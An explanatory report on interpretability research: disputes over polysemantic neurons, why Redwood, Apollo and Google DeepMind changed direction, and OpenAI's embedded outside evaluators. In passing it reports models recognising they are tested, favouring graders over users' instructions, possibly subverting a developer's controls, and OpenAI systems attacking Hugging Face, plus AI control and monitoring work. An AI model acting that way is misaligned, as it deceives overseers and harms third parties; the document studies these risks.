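The second dispute is about whether researchers need sparse autoencoders or similar tools to make networks readable. Nick Cammarata helped produce the evidence that they do. At OpenAI, he worked on Inception v1, in which one neuron responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the original description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to respond to several unrelated things.

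Superposition became the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. If it was right, knowing that a neuron responds to cars would not help a researcher guess that it also responds to cats, and researchers would have to separate the features before they could study the network.

In October 2026, Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argues that the neuron detects only the V shape that cats and cars share, and that it seemed to respond to unrelated things only because researchers had sorted the images by object. An outsider could test this by showing Inception v1 the same shape in pictures of other things, and cats and cars with the shape removed. His account also needs to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

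A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also respond to mixtures of features when a network has no more features than neurons but represents them along directions that do not align with individual neurons. Apollo tested this possibility with its Local Interaction Basis.

Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which was the original example of superposition in a real network. A car feature appeared to spread across neurons that detect dogs, and they thought later neurons recovered the car from the combination of those neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature this way.

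He then retrained Inception v1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret in the improved network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a neuron might respond to all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, such sharing should have been much more common in the smaller networks.

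Leiphone exaggerated this result in an article headlined *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which claimed that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly readable. Cammarata's figure was for one layer of an image model he had redesigned.

Earlier work on the original network also complicates his account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and split some mixed neurons into cleaner features. A researcher who examines neurons one at a time will miss a curve detector that exists only as a combination of them. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how important such combinations are.

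### From image models to language models

For language models, Cammarata's essay gives preliminary estimates. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, his team judged that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. In the usual design, a neuron multiplies two quantities:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

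The SiLU function nearly switches the neuron off when the gate is strongly negative. When the gate is open, "up" can be positive or negative, which gives the neuron its two poles.

Earlier results were far worse. In 2023, Anthropic scored the median neuron in a small language model zero out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have improved, but the definition of success has also changed. Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job for a neuron.

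He explains many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds uses related to its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Seeing this development during training provides good evidence that a neuron's meanings are related. Without that history, the explanation could be made to fit almost any neuron, because a person can connect almost any two ideas in a few steps.

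### Three tests of neurons

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata and McGrath, published more systematic results on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these subnetworks each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers can concentrate on the strongest 7.8%, which makes their work much more manageable.

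A 2.9% rise in loss matters more than it sounds. In the small language model that Bushnaq's team decomposed, a loss about 5% higher was equal to that of an earlier version with only 27% of the training. The two models are too different for an exact comparison, but the weak activations may still support abilities that took a lot of training to acquire.

Pruning also doesn't refute superposition, because superposition relies on most features being absent at any moment. A neuron could be inactive on 92% of tokens and respond to two unrelated things on the rest. The second test addresses this possibility more directly.

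For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activated it and how later ones used its output. They grouped similar patterns into modes, each representing one function. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron mainly associated with Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team found that some neurons really are polysemantic, but that neurons usually had few modes.

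By this count, a neuron like the one that adds "John" in Llama can have a single function even though the texts that activate it look unrelated. But the count depends on the rule for grouping patterns, and a looser rule will produce fewer modes.

In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate strongly in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy. For a neuron described as responding to Colorado, for example, few random passages are about the state. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would better test whether the description is precise.

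The simulation test was harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. The score was

share recovered = damage repaired by the guesses / damage that the best possible replacement could repair

The guesses recovered 73%. This measure improves on Transluce's 2024 correlation scores because it tests whether a description captures the activations that matter to the model's output. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, so the descriptions were useful beyond the examples used to produce them.

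Researchers outside Goodfire have partly confirmed these findings. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these had some recognisable connection to the fact. A neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions. Anthropic owns or has owned shares in Goodfire, so a replication by a university group would be more independent.

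### What readable neurons would explain

Cammarata's critics question how much his findings would help even if he is right about single neurons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays their comments from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

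None of the three critics is hostile to the field, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss. Potts had defended it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, and McGrath thanked Potts and Nanda for comments on his essay about intentional design.

Potts commented before the November results appeared, and those results partly address his comment by providing measurements to support the claim about neurons. They do less to address Hilton's. His 0.01% can't be an exact measurement, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a network people understand, but knowing what each part responds to is very different from knowing how the parts produce an answer. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so there are about 206 million possible pairs between one layer and the next. Accurate descriptions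 of individual neurons wouldn't explain how they work together to solve an equation or plan a deception.

The list would also leave out the attention layers. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam predicted that researchers would need several tools, including parameter decomposition for attention. He described only the layers of neurons as already fairly easy to study. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that they do not amount to a full solution.

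Goodfire's commercial interest in this claim is more mixed than its interest in intentional design. Readable neurons make its whole approach look more promising and could make interpretability more useful. The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But if customers can study neurons directly, they have less need for the specially trained autoencoders that Goodfire used in Ember and at Rakuten, which could make Goodfire's expertise easier to replace.

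### The choice of texts

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argued that the results depend on which texts the researchers use. If a neuron responds to the Titanic in ordinary web pages, its description will seem complete as long as the test consists of similar pages. Safety researchers need to know what the neuron does when the input is strange or someone is trying to manipulate the model. The post suggests a simple standard: an explanation of a model's internals should help predict its behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

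Its proposed tests include random strings of words, jailbreaks, system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and "glitch tokens" (rare tokens that cause bizarre behaviour). Another test would show a model observations from a newly invented environment with random rules and ask it to predict the next one. The model would have to learn the rules from the prompt, so familiar topics such as Colorado would not help explain its answer.

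This criticism seems stronger than a general complaint about small samples. Redwood's explanation of the parentheses network scored well partly because the test strings were random. Earlier research on language models had also found that neuron descriptions change with the dataset. A neuron could be perfectly predictable on ordinary text but have another function that only appears during a jailbreak. Goodfire's finding that agents can write inputs that activate a neuron unusually strongly partly addresses the problem, but the agents base those inputs on the existing description.

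Outsiders can run most of these tests on Qwen and Llama, whose weights are public, and can repeat the work on Inception v1 with little compute. The claim that the same pattern holds in closed frontier models is harder to check, because only their developers can examine the neurons.

To test whether neurons are arbitrary mixtures, researchers could show people texts that activate real neurons and texts that activate artificial mixtures of unrelated neurons, without saying which are which. If people found equally convincing explanations for both, recursive generalization would be too flexible, because it could also explain arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata would have a strong case if people could easily tell the two apart across many models and kinds of text.

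A separate experiment could test whether readable neurons help people understand a network. One group would receive neuron descriptions and the connections between them, while another would receive only the prompts. Before anyone ran the model on unfamiliar tasks, both groups would predict when it would fail. If the first group did no better, Hilton could be right about how little researchers understand even if Cammarata is right about the neurons.

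## The organisations' own explanations for leaving interpretability

Buck Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should never have worked on interpretability. Apollo's leaders have not publicly explained why they stopped their interpretability work, and the best account comes from Lee Sharkey, who led the team that Apollo dropped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which doesn't depend on donors or investors, changed direction in 2025 and explained why at length.

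People who know how a decision turned out tend to remember it as a sensible plan, even when doubts and accidents shaped it. Statements made at the time are a useful check on these later accounts.

### Redwood's doubts

Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on interpretability together at Redwood, give the fullest account of its departure from the field in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood published the podcast in January 2026, about three years after the main events.

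Redwood began working on interpretability in late 2021. Anthropic had shared its unpublished research on transformers, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Redwood, thought the plan was reasonable. Shlegeris also believed the work suited his talent for inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers this reason the worst part of the decision, because that talent turned out to have little to do with producing useful research.

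By late 2022, two lines of work had shaken their confidence. One, causal scrubbing, gave low scores to explanations that Redwood's researchers had believed. In the other, which Redwood mostly never published, Greenblatt tried to find out how language models with two to four layers compute whether "is" or "was" is more likely to be the next word.

Greenblatt rewrote the model's calculation as a sum of simpler effects. In outline,

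preference for "is" = Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖ + …

Here aᵢ is the effect of one word by itself, bᵢⱼ is an adjustment for a pair of words, and cᵢⱼₖ is an adjustment for a group of three. In an invented example, the date "1987" might favour "was", while "1987" together with "still" might shift the prediction back towards "is". The calculation soon becomes unmanageable, because a text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five.

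Greenblatt read a huge amount of web text and found that the model's behaviour followed a large number of small rules, many of which partly cancelled one another. For example, the model paid more attention to some words if they had a capital letter. He could list some of the rules, but found no simple way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour other than training another model.

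He had deliberately chosen a question for its importance to the model's performance, not because it looked easy. He concluded that other researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation. In a hypothetical example, switching off a mechanism removes 20% of a model's preference for "is". This proves that the mechanism contributes, but the other 80% might come from hundreds of smaller ones.

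This unpublished work gave Redwood good reason to lose confidence, but it is weak evidence for outsiders, who can't check it. Greenblatt also warned that results from such small models might not fully apply to larger ones, although he thought larger models were mostly no easier to understand.

Around December 2022, Shlegeris spent a week's break in Redwood's interpretability bootcamp wondering whether the research made sense. He and Greenblatt also tried to list problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. For most of these problems, the sensible first project didn't require the detailed, human-readable explanations that Redwood had been trying to produce.

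### After the doubts

In the first half of 2023, before Redwood left interpretability, its researchers looked for problems on which a model's internals would give them an advantage over behavioural methods. They tried to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, using methods partly inspired by causal scrubbing, but simple methods did better. Simple methods also did best in a project on measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the measurements that people use to judge it.

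Redwood Research's next direction came partly from a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She asked what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems immediately. Greenblatt spent months on the question, and Redwood now works mainly on AI control, which aims to limit the harm AI systems could do even if they were trying to cause it.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt say the new work better suits their strengths. They enjoy thinking about what to do when time is short, resources are limited and an AI company is behaving recklessly. Ambitious interpretability gave them little chance to do this, because its goal was a method good enough to make such compromises unnecessary.

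Greenblatt also attributes many of the mistakes to "generically not being very good researchers". He spent too long on software infrastructure, and the team often developed elaborate methods before it had a question that needed them. Shlegeris suggests that they should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, running simple experiments and reporting what they saw. This doesn't quite fit his conclusion that Redwood should have avoided interpretability, because it describes a different way of doing it.

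Outside critics made some of the same points in a review written as Redwood was moving away from interpretability. They argued that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, and that this contributed to at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They also thought many REMIX projects had failed predictably because the junior participants had too little guidance. They considered the paper on the GPT-2 circuit impressive, but no more so than work by two independent researchers or two doctoral students with far less money.

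If the critics are right, Redwood's experience is weaker evidence about interpretability than Shlegeris and Greenblatt believe. A more experienced team might have chosen better projects or noticed sooner that simple methods worked. But it might have found the "is" and "was" mechanism just as complicated.

The record from 2022 is also messier than the later account. Redwood was still recruiting for REMIX in October, but Greenblatt remembers that he and Shlegeris were already much more pessimistic before the programme began. The low scores and failed projects probably did matter, since Redwood published some of the scores at the time. The classroom story calls for more caution because Shlegeris has told it before, and stories often get neater with retelling.

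### Apollo's quiet change

In December 2024, Apollo Research was still planning to expand its interpretability work. It argued that most interpretability research followed directions that frontier AI companies had chosen, and that an organisation outside those companies should improve and challenge the methods. Apollo wanted to become that organisation and was looking for a large funder.

Sharkey had joined Goodfire within about four months.

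| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | Apollo announces plans to enlarge its interpretability team and find new methods |
| 25 January 2025 | Apollo posts its first work on parameter decomposition |
| 6 February 2025 | Apollo posts its paper on detecting deception with probes |
| By 17 April 2025 | Sharkey has moved to Goodfire |
| 27 August 2025 | Sharkey explains the move in an interview |
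| 20 January 2026 | Apollo announces its conversion to a public benefit corporation |
| 13 May 2026 | Apollo describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance |

The latest interpretability post on *Apollo Research (org)*, a forum page that collects the group's writing, is from 14 April 2025. The next post on the page, from January 2026, argues for selling AI safety products.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey said Apollo's leaders had decided that it was probably better "to really double down on the evals side of things". This left his team "a bit in the lurch", though he said everyone agreed the decision was right. Goodfire seemed a natural place to continue the work.

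Sharkey said what Apollo chose but not why. He did not say whether a funder had turned Apollo down, whether its leaders had lost faith in the research, or whether AI companies were asking for more evaluations than Apollo could deliver. He had reasons to be tactful, since he had co-founded Apollo, remained somewhat involved with it, and was speaking as an employee of the company that had hired his team.

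His dates are a little uncertain too. He recalled introducing two of Goodfire's founders to each other perhaps six months before Apollo decided, and Goodfire had announced its seed round by mid-August 2024. If six months is right, Apollo decided by mid-February 2025, within about two months of saying it wanted to expand its interpretability team.

Apollo no longer had a team dedicated to developing interpretability methods, but it still considered them useful. In September 2025, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that developers should use many different methods to detect scheming, including probes and other kinds of interpretability, and keep some of them out of training.

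#### The new company

In December 2024, Apollo Research had just gained nonprofit status in the United States and planned to leave its fiscal sponsor in the next quarter. A year later, Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation instead. It expected AI safety to be a large market and thought it would be hard to meet the demand as a nonprofit. It had been open about this possibility since 2023.

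The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round. Other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and Juniper Ventures, which has also invested in Goodfire. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to accept, but it did not say how much it raised. The money was for a new product team, while philanthropy would continue to support governance and some of the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, was the first director with a mandate to prioritise Apollo's mission.

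The product is Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write and run code. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), a customer's security team sets firm limits and its engineers choose the other settings. One part of Watcher follows agents as they work and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. Another part analyses current and past runs to find out what went wrong. It looks for failures such as leaking secrets and exceeding a task's scope.

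Watcher can judge agents by their actions, so Apollo can sell it without first working out how to decompose a network. This gives it a commercial advantage over Sharkey's research. But the conversion came at least nine months after Sharkey left, so it doesn't prove that Apollo dropped interpretability to please investors.

The same update complicates Sharkey's explanation. Apollo had given up interpretability to concentrate on evaluations, but by May 2026 evaluations were only its second priority in scheming research. Its first was to understand whether and how scheming will arise in future models, because it can't learn this from tests of today's models. Apollo's leaders may have had a consistent interest in scheming and changed their methods as they learned more, or they may have followed the best opportunity each year. Neither the update nor the conversion announcement explains the decision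 to give up interpretability.

#### Conjecture and the movement of researchers

Lee Sharkey's profile from MATS, a research training programme, lists him as a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety startup, before he co-founded Apollo. At Conjecture he worked on sparse autoencoders as a way to deal with superposition.

His career doesn't explain why Conjecture changed course, because a researcher's departure can be either a cause or a result of an employer losing interest. Conjecture's case therefore isn't evidence for or against any particular explanation.

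Other Apollo researchers also stayed in the field. Stefan Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's staff profile.

### Pragmatic interpretability at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had also wanted to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Nanda had already begun to change his mind by September 2025, when the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him about the danger of treating interpretability as a complete solution. He no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive, though he doubted that anything else could.

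In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the team published its new plan, Nanda traced part of the change to the team's work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve measures such as how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model, but he did not think he had learned much from this. The team got clearer answers when it began to ask what the autoencoders were useful for. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

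He also cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared perfectly aligned, but it often recognised it was being tested, so the result meant little. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being in a test with its activations on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. This seemed to stop the model from recognising the test, so they could resume testing its alignment. Nanda emphasised how simple the method was and said that ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to it.

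The team now starts from a problem that could matter for advanced AI, such as making a model believe it isn't being tested. It then chooses a proxy task, a smaller problem that researchers can study on current models with a clear measure of success. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or problem.

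This is a smaller change than Redwood's or Apollo's. The team still studies models' internals, and Nanda, Smith and colleagues call on other interpretability researchers to join them in their plan. Nanda thinks the field's skills are useful even when a project doesn't involve internals. For example, if a model put a security flaw in important monitoring code, someone would have to work out whether it did so deliberately or was confused. Transluce's investigations of agents use similar skills.

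One commenter on the plan by Nanda, Smith and colleagues objected that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve misalignment and was settling for small improvements, citing Shlegeris's interest in cheap measures for AI companies as an example. Greenblatt similarly thinks AI safety researchers make too few ambitious bets, and he wonders whether Redwood overcorrected after its interpretability work.

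The objection has some merit, because a two-week check favours projects that show results quickly. The parameter decomposition work took more than a year to progress from toy models to a small language model, and such a check might have ended it early. But the check would also have saved Redwood from spending so long on methods that couldn't beat simple ones.

### Five possible explanations

Organisations rarely change direction for only one reason, but it is still useful to ask what we would expect to see if each of five common explanations were the main one.

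| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Redwood | Apollo | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak results | Leaders criticise specific results before the change, and the researchers give up the methods | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit |
| Better uses of the same people | The researchers stay and move to work that already looks more promising | Partial fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Competition from labs | Leaders say the labs do the work better | Poor fit | Poor fit | Does not apply |
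| Lack of funds | The work ends when money is short, and richer groups continue | Poor fit | Possible | Poor fit |
| Loss of key staff | Researchers leave first, and the work ends afterwards | Poor fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |

The explanation that weak results drove organisations away from interpretability fits Redwood best. Redwood's low scores came before it changed direction, and its leaders gave up the methods that had produced them. Disappointment with sparse autoencoders led Google DeepMind to change its interpretability goals but not to leave the field. The explanation fits Apollo poorly. Apollo's December 2024 update called current methods flawed, but gave this as a reason to do more research, and it described early results from parameter decomposition as encouraging. The people who knew those results best continued the work at Goodfire. Hobbhahn and Apollo's other leaders may have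 been less impressed, but they haven't said so.

Nanda mostly argues that the same people could be put to better use. He asks which important problems suit interpretability researchers, whether or not the work counts as interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt make a similar argument, and their first paper on AI control supports it, since two or three people finished it in about four months, much faster than their earlier projects. But they hadn't yet developed that research programme when they lost confidence in interpretability, and they spent much of 2023 on other projects first, so the success of AI control helps justify the decision to leave but can't have caused it. Apollo's leaders may have found a better use for the organisation's money and attention, but not for its interpretability researchers, who left.

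Competition from labs affected Redwood mainly through hiring. Shlegeris remembers competing with Anthropic for researchers, and regrets that the pressure made Redwood exaggerate its success in an earlier project. But he and Greenblatt left because they thought the field as a whole understood less than its papers implied, not because they thought Anthropic was doing interpretability better. Greenblatt fears that Anthropic relies on interpretability too much. Apollo argued that the labs' dominance made an independent group more necessary. Goodfire has grown despite facing the same competitors, which also weakens the case that competition drives organisations out of interpretability.

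Labs' control over access to their models gives them a less direct advantage. Apollo could test the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 before its release without examining the model's internals. Interpretability research on o1 would have required much deeper access. This difference may have made evaluations easier to sell, although Apollo has not given it as a reason for leaving interpretability.

Lack of funds is a more plausible explanation for Apollo than for the others. In December 2024, it was still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars a year, and its leaders complained that fundraising took time away from research and management. They wanted a large funder specifically for interpretability. But Apollo had enough money for about nine months, had hired five people in the previous six months, and was earning some income from governments and AI companies, so it was not close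 to running out. It was also helping a large philanthropist plan a programme to support the whole field. If that money never came, that could explain why Apollo gave up its plan so quickly, but nobody involved has said what happened.

In the interview, Nathan Labenz suggested that Goodfire's $50 million and greater computing power had helped persuade Sharkey's team to join, and could be a long-term advantage over Apollo's philanthropic funding. Sharkey agreed completely. Goodfire's money and computing power help explain where the researchers went, but they might have gone there even if Apollo had been well funded.

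Redwood had more than a year of Open Philanthropy funding left when Shlegeris had his doubts, but it had lost a $6.6 million grant, more than half the size of Open Philanthropy's latest one. The grant was from the FTX Future Fund, a charity that depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the money never arrived because the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give research reasons for the decision, but given the timing, money may also have added to the pressure.

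It is hard to tell whether the loss of key staff led organisations to leave interpretability or resulted from it. About ten people had left Redwood by the time the outside critics wrote, including two who co-wrote the causal scrubbing work. But some of them lost their jobs because Redwood had changed direction, and the two people who now give the main account of Redwood's doubts about interpretability both stayed. Nanda also stayed at Google DeepMind.

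Sharkey says Apollo decided to end the work before the departures. But he was one of the leaders and knew Goodfire's founders well, so if he had been considering a move, the others might have found it easier to end the work. Messages from early 2025 could settle whether this happened, which a friendly interview months later can't do.

### The reply from those who stayed

Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, has publicly argued against pessimism about interpretability, including in his essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which Goodfire published in July 2025. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, he argued that understanding models is achievable because researchers have complete access to the network. A researcher with a model's weights can measure every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, while a neuroscientist can record only a small part of a living brain.

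Greenblatt's experience is good evidence against this argument. He had complete access to his small models too, and still couldn't explain how they chose between "is" and "was". Access lets researchers test explanations, but doesn't guarantee that a short one exists. Ho also needs investors and customers to share his optimism, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

More generally, Shlegeris is pessimistic because he doubts that neural networks contain natural units like the proteins in a cell. Biologists can explain much of what happens in a cell in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein affect one another far more than they affect anything else. If he is right that neural networks lack such units, any description simpler than the full calculation will leave out a lot.

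Sharkey replies that researchers have been looking for the units in the wrong place. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he imagined a network that recognises cats. A researcher who studies its activations might find one pattern for sitting cats and another for standing cats. But the network might process both in exactly the same way, so the difference, though real, wouldn't affect what the network does. Sharkey therefore wants to identify the network's calculations first and use them to decide which patterns matter.

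Sharkey gave a related example in a June 2025 interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Sparse autoencoders might find separate features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen, yet the three point in similar directions. If features were the basic units of the network, this similarity would be hard to explain. He suspects that they are similar because the network later does the same calculation on everything German. He admits that the calculations might have a hidden structure of their own, in which case his method would only move the problem elsewhere.

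Goodfire's later work gives him some support, since Bushnaq's team found about the same number of pieces in a small language model regardless of how many they allowed. Redwood published its podcast before that result. Using the method on Greenblatt's old question would be a direct test. If a few hundred pieces could account for most of a model's choice between "is" and "was", Shlegeris's objection would look much weaker.

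The two sides agree on more than one would expect from their careers. Sharkey told Filan that people will probably never understand everything in a large model. He wants researchers to have "solid ground to stand on" when they investigate something specific, such as deception, and expects AI to do much of the work. Shlegeris thinks interpretability may still be worthwhile for reasons other than those that first attracted Redwood. Greenblatt would like researchers to train models to translate another model's internal reasoning into words, which is close to what Transluce and Anthropic have since done with their decoders and autoencoders.

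They disagree more about how much developers should depend on the research. Amodei argues that better interpretability could greatly improve developers' ability to set limits on a model's mistakes. Greenblatt accepts that success would be extremely valuable. But he thinks mechanistic interpretability is very unlikely to solve most safety problems in time, given the field's past rate of progress and how soon Anthropic expects very powerful AI.

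Potts called 2025 "an awkward time for interpretability research", when successes were accumulating quickly but outsiders remained sceptical or dismissive. In the June 2025 interview, Sharkey was cautious about predicting when his own method would work on larger models, but said he hoped it would take between three months and three years.

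## Outside researchers inside OpenAI: access, payment and independence

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would carry out embedded assessments at the company: Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, which evaluates AI models' capabilities and risks. Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce all began with interpretability, but only Goodfire is there mainly to study the internals of OpenAI's models.

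Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's autonomous systems to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company developing it before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Testing the model alone would not reveal other risks that depend on the developer's procedures, such as monitors that miss some of the places where the model runs.

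After the attack, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

### What the four groups agreed to

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the assessments, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms. All four groups may publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

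| Term | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | What do a model's internals reveal about faults in training? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
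| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Undisclosed | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December; number of staff undisclosed |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their written reasoning, transcripts, selected evaluations and safety documents |
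| Payment | Unclear | Undisclosed | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Main audience | The public, through two reports | OpenAI's own researchers | The public, under the programme's general aim | The public, through one report |
| Right to publish | Yes, including what it could not assess | Yes, as the work progresses | Yes | Yes, except results on internal-only models |
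| OpenAI's power to redact | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This makes the unclear entries in the payment row less suspicious.

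Apollo's assessment has the most ambitious scope. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has a particular reason to doubt the claim about training. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it found that models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

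Such claims are easier to refute than to confirm. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but a search that finds none proves much less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance that n randomly chosen tasks include no attempt is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This is about 37% for 10,000 tasks and 5% for 30,000. If the model had done a million tasks for OpenAI, it would have made about 100 attempts. Apollo will also see the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, so it doesn't have to search at random. But those records leave out what the monitors missed, and Apollo is trying to find out how much they missed.

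METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's tests more than OpenAI's models. A good score on a poor test for deception is falsely reassuring. This resembles Transluce's work with Docent, since much of the evidence is transcripts. Transluce may use some of its own tools, but its list of what it can see does not mention activations.

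### Demand for a look inside

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This arrangement is better evidence of demand than a survey or a market forecast, because OpenAI has to give outsiders access to some of its most sensitive work.

The agreement doesn't yet show that OpenAI will pay for interpretability. Goodfire may be charging for its work or doing it for free to gain experience with frontier models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable another way. If OpenAI is paying and renews the contract after the pilot, that will be stronger evidence of demand for interpretability than Rakuten's business, because OpenAI has the money and staff to build its own tools.

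Even a renewed contract would not show whether Goodfire had found anything that cheaper methods would have missed. OpenAI could test this by giving Goodfire and METR the same training run and asking each to report its faults before seeing the other's results. METR will have transcripts and monitoring records to search, so a serious fault that only Goodfire found would be a good reason to pay for interpretability. A pilot at one company after an unusually bad summer also can't show how many other labs would buy the service, or whether OpenAI would keep buying it once its own staff had learned the methods.

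Apollo and Transluce instead offer OpenAI public evidence about its safety from people it doesn't employ. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, so its demand for them is partly political and may not last if the politics change. Transluce's pilot is no evidence that OpenAI would pay for such work, because Transluce has to cover its staff's salaries from its other income.

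The difference in audience also helps explain why Apollo and Transluce could move so far from interpretability and still be useful to a frontier lab. Readers of a public report can't inspect the model, so an account of it lying during a task, with the transcript, is easier for them to judge than a claim about a direction in its activations. OpenAI's researchers can test a claim about activations themselves by changing the activations or the training data and observing the effect.

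### What the public will learn

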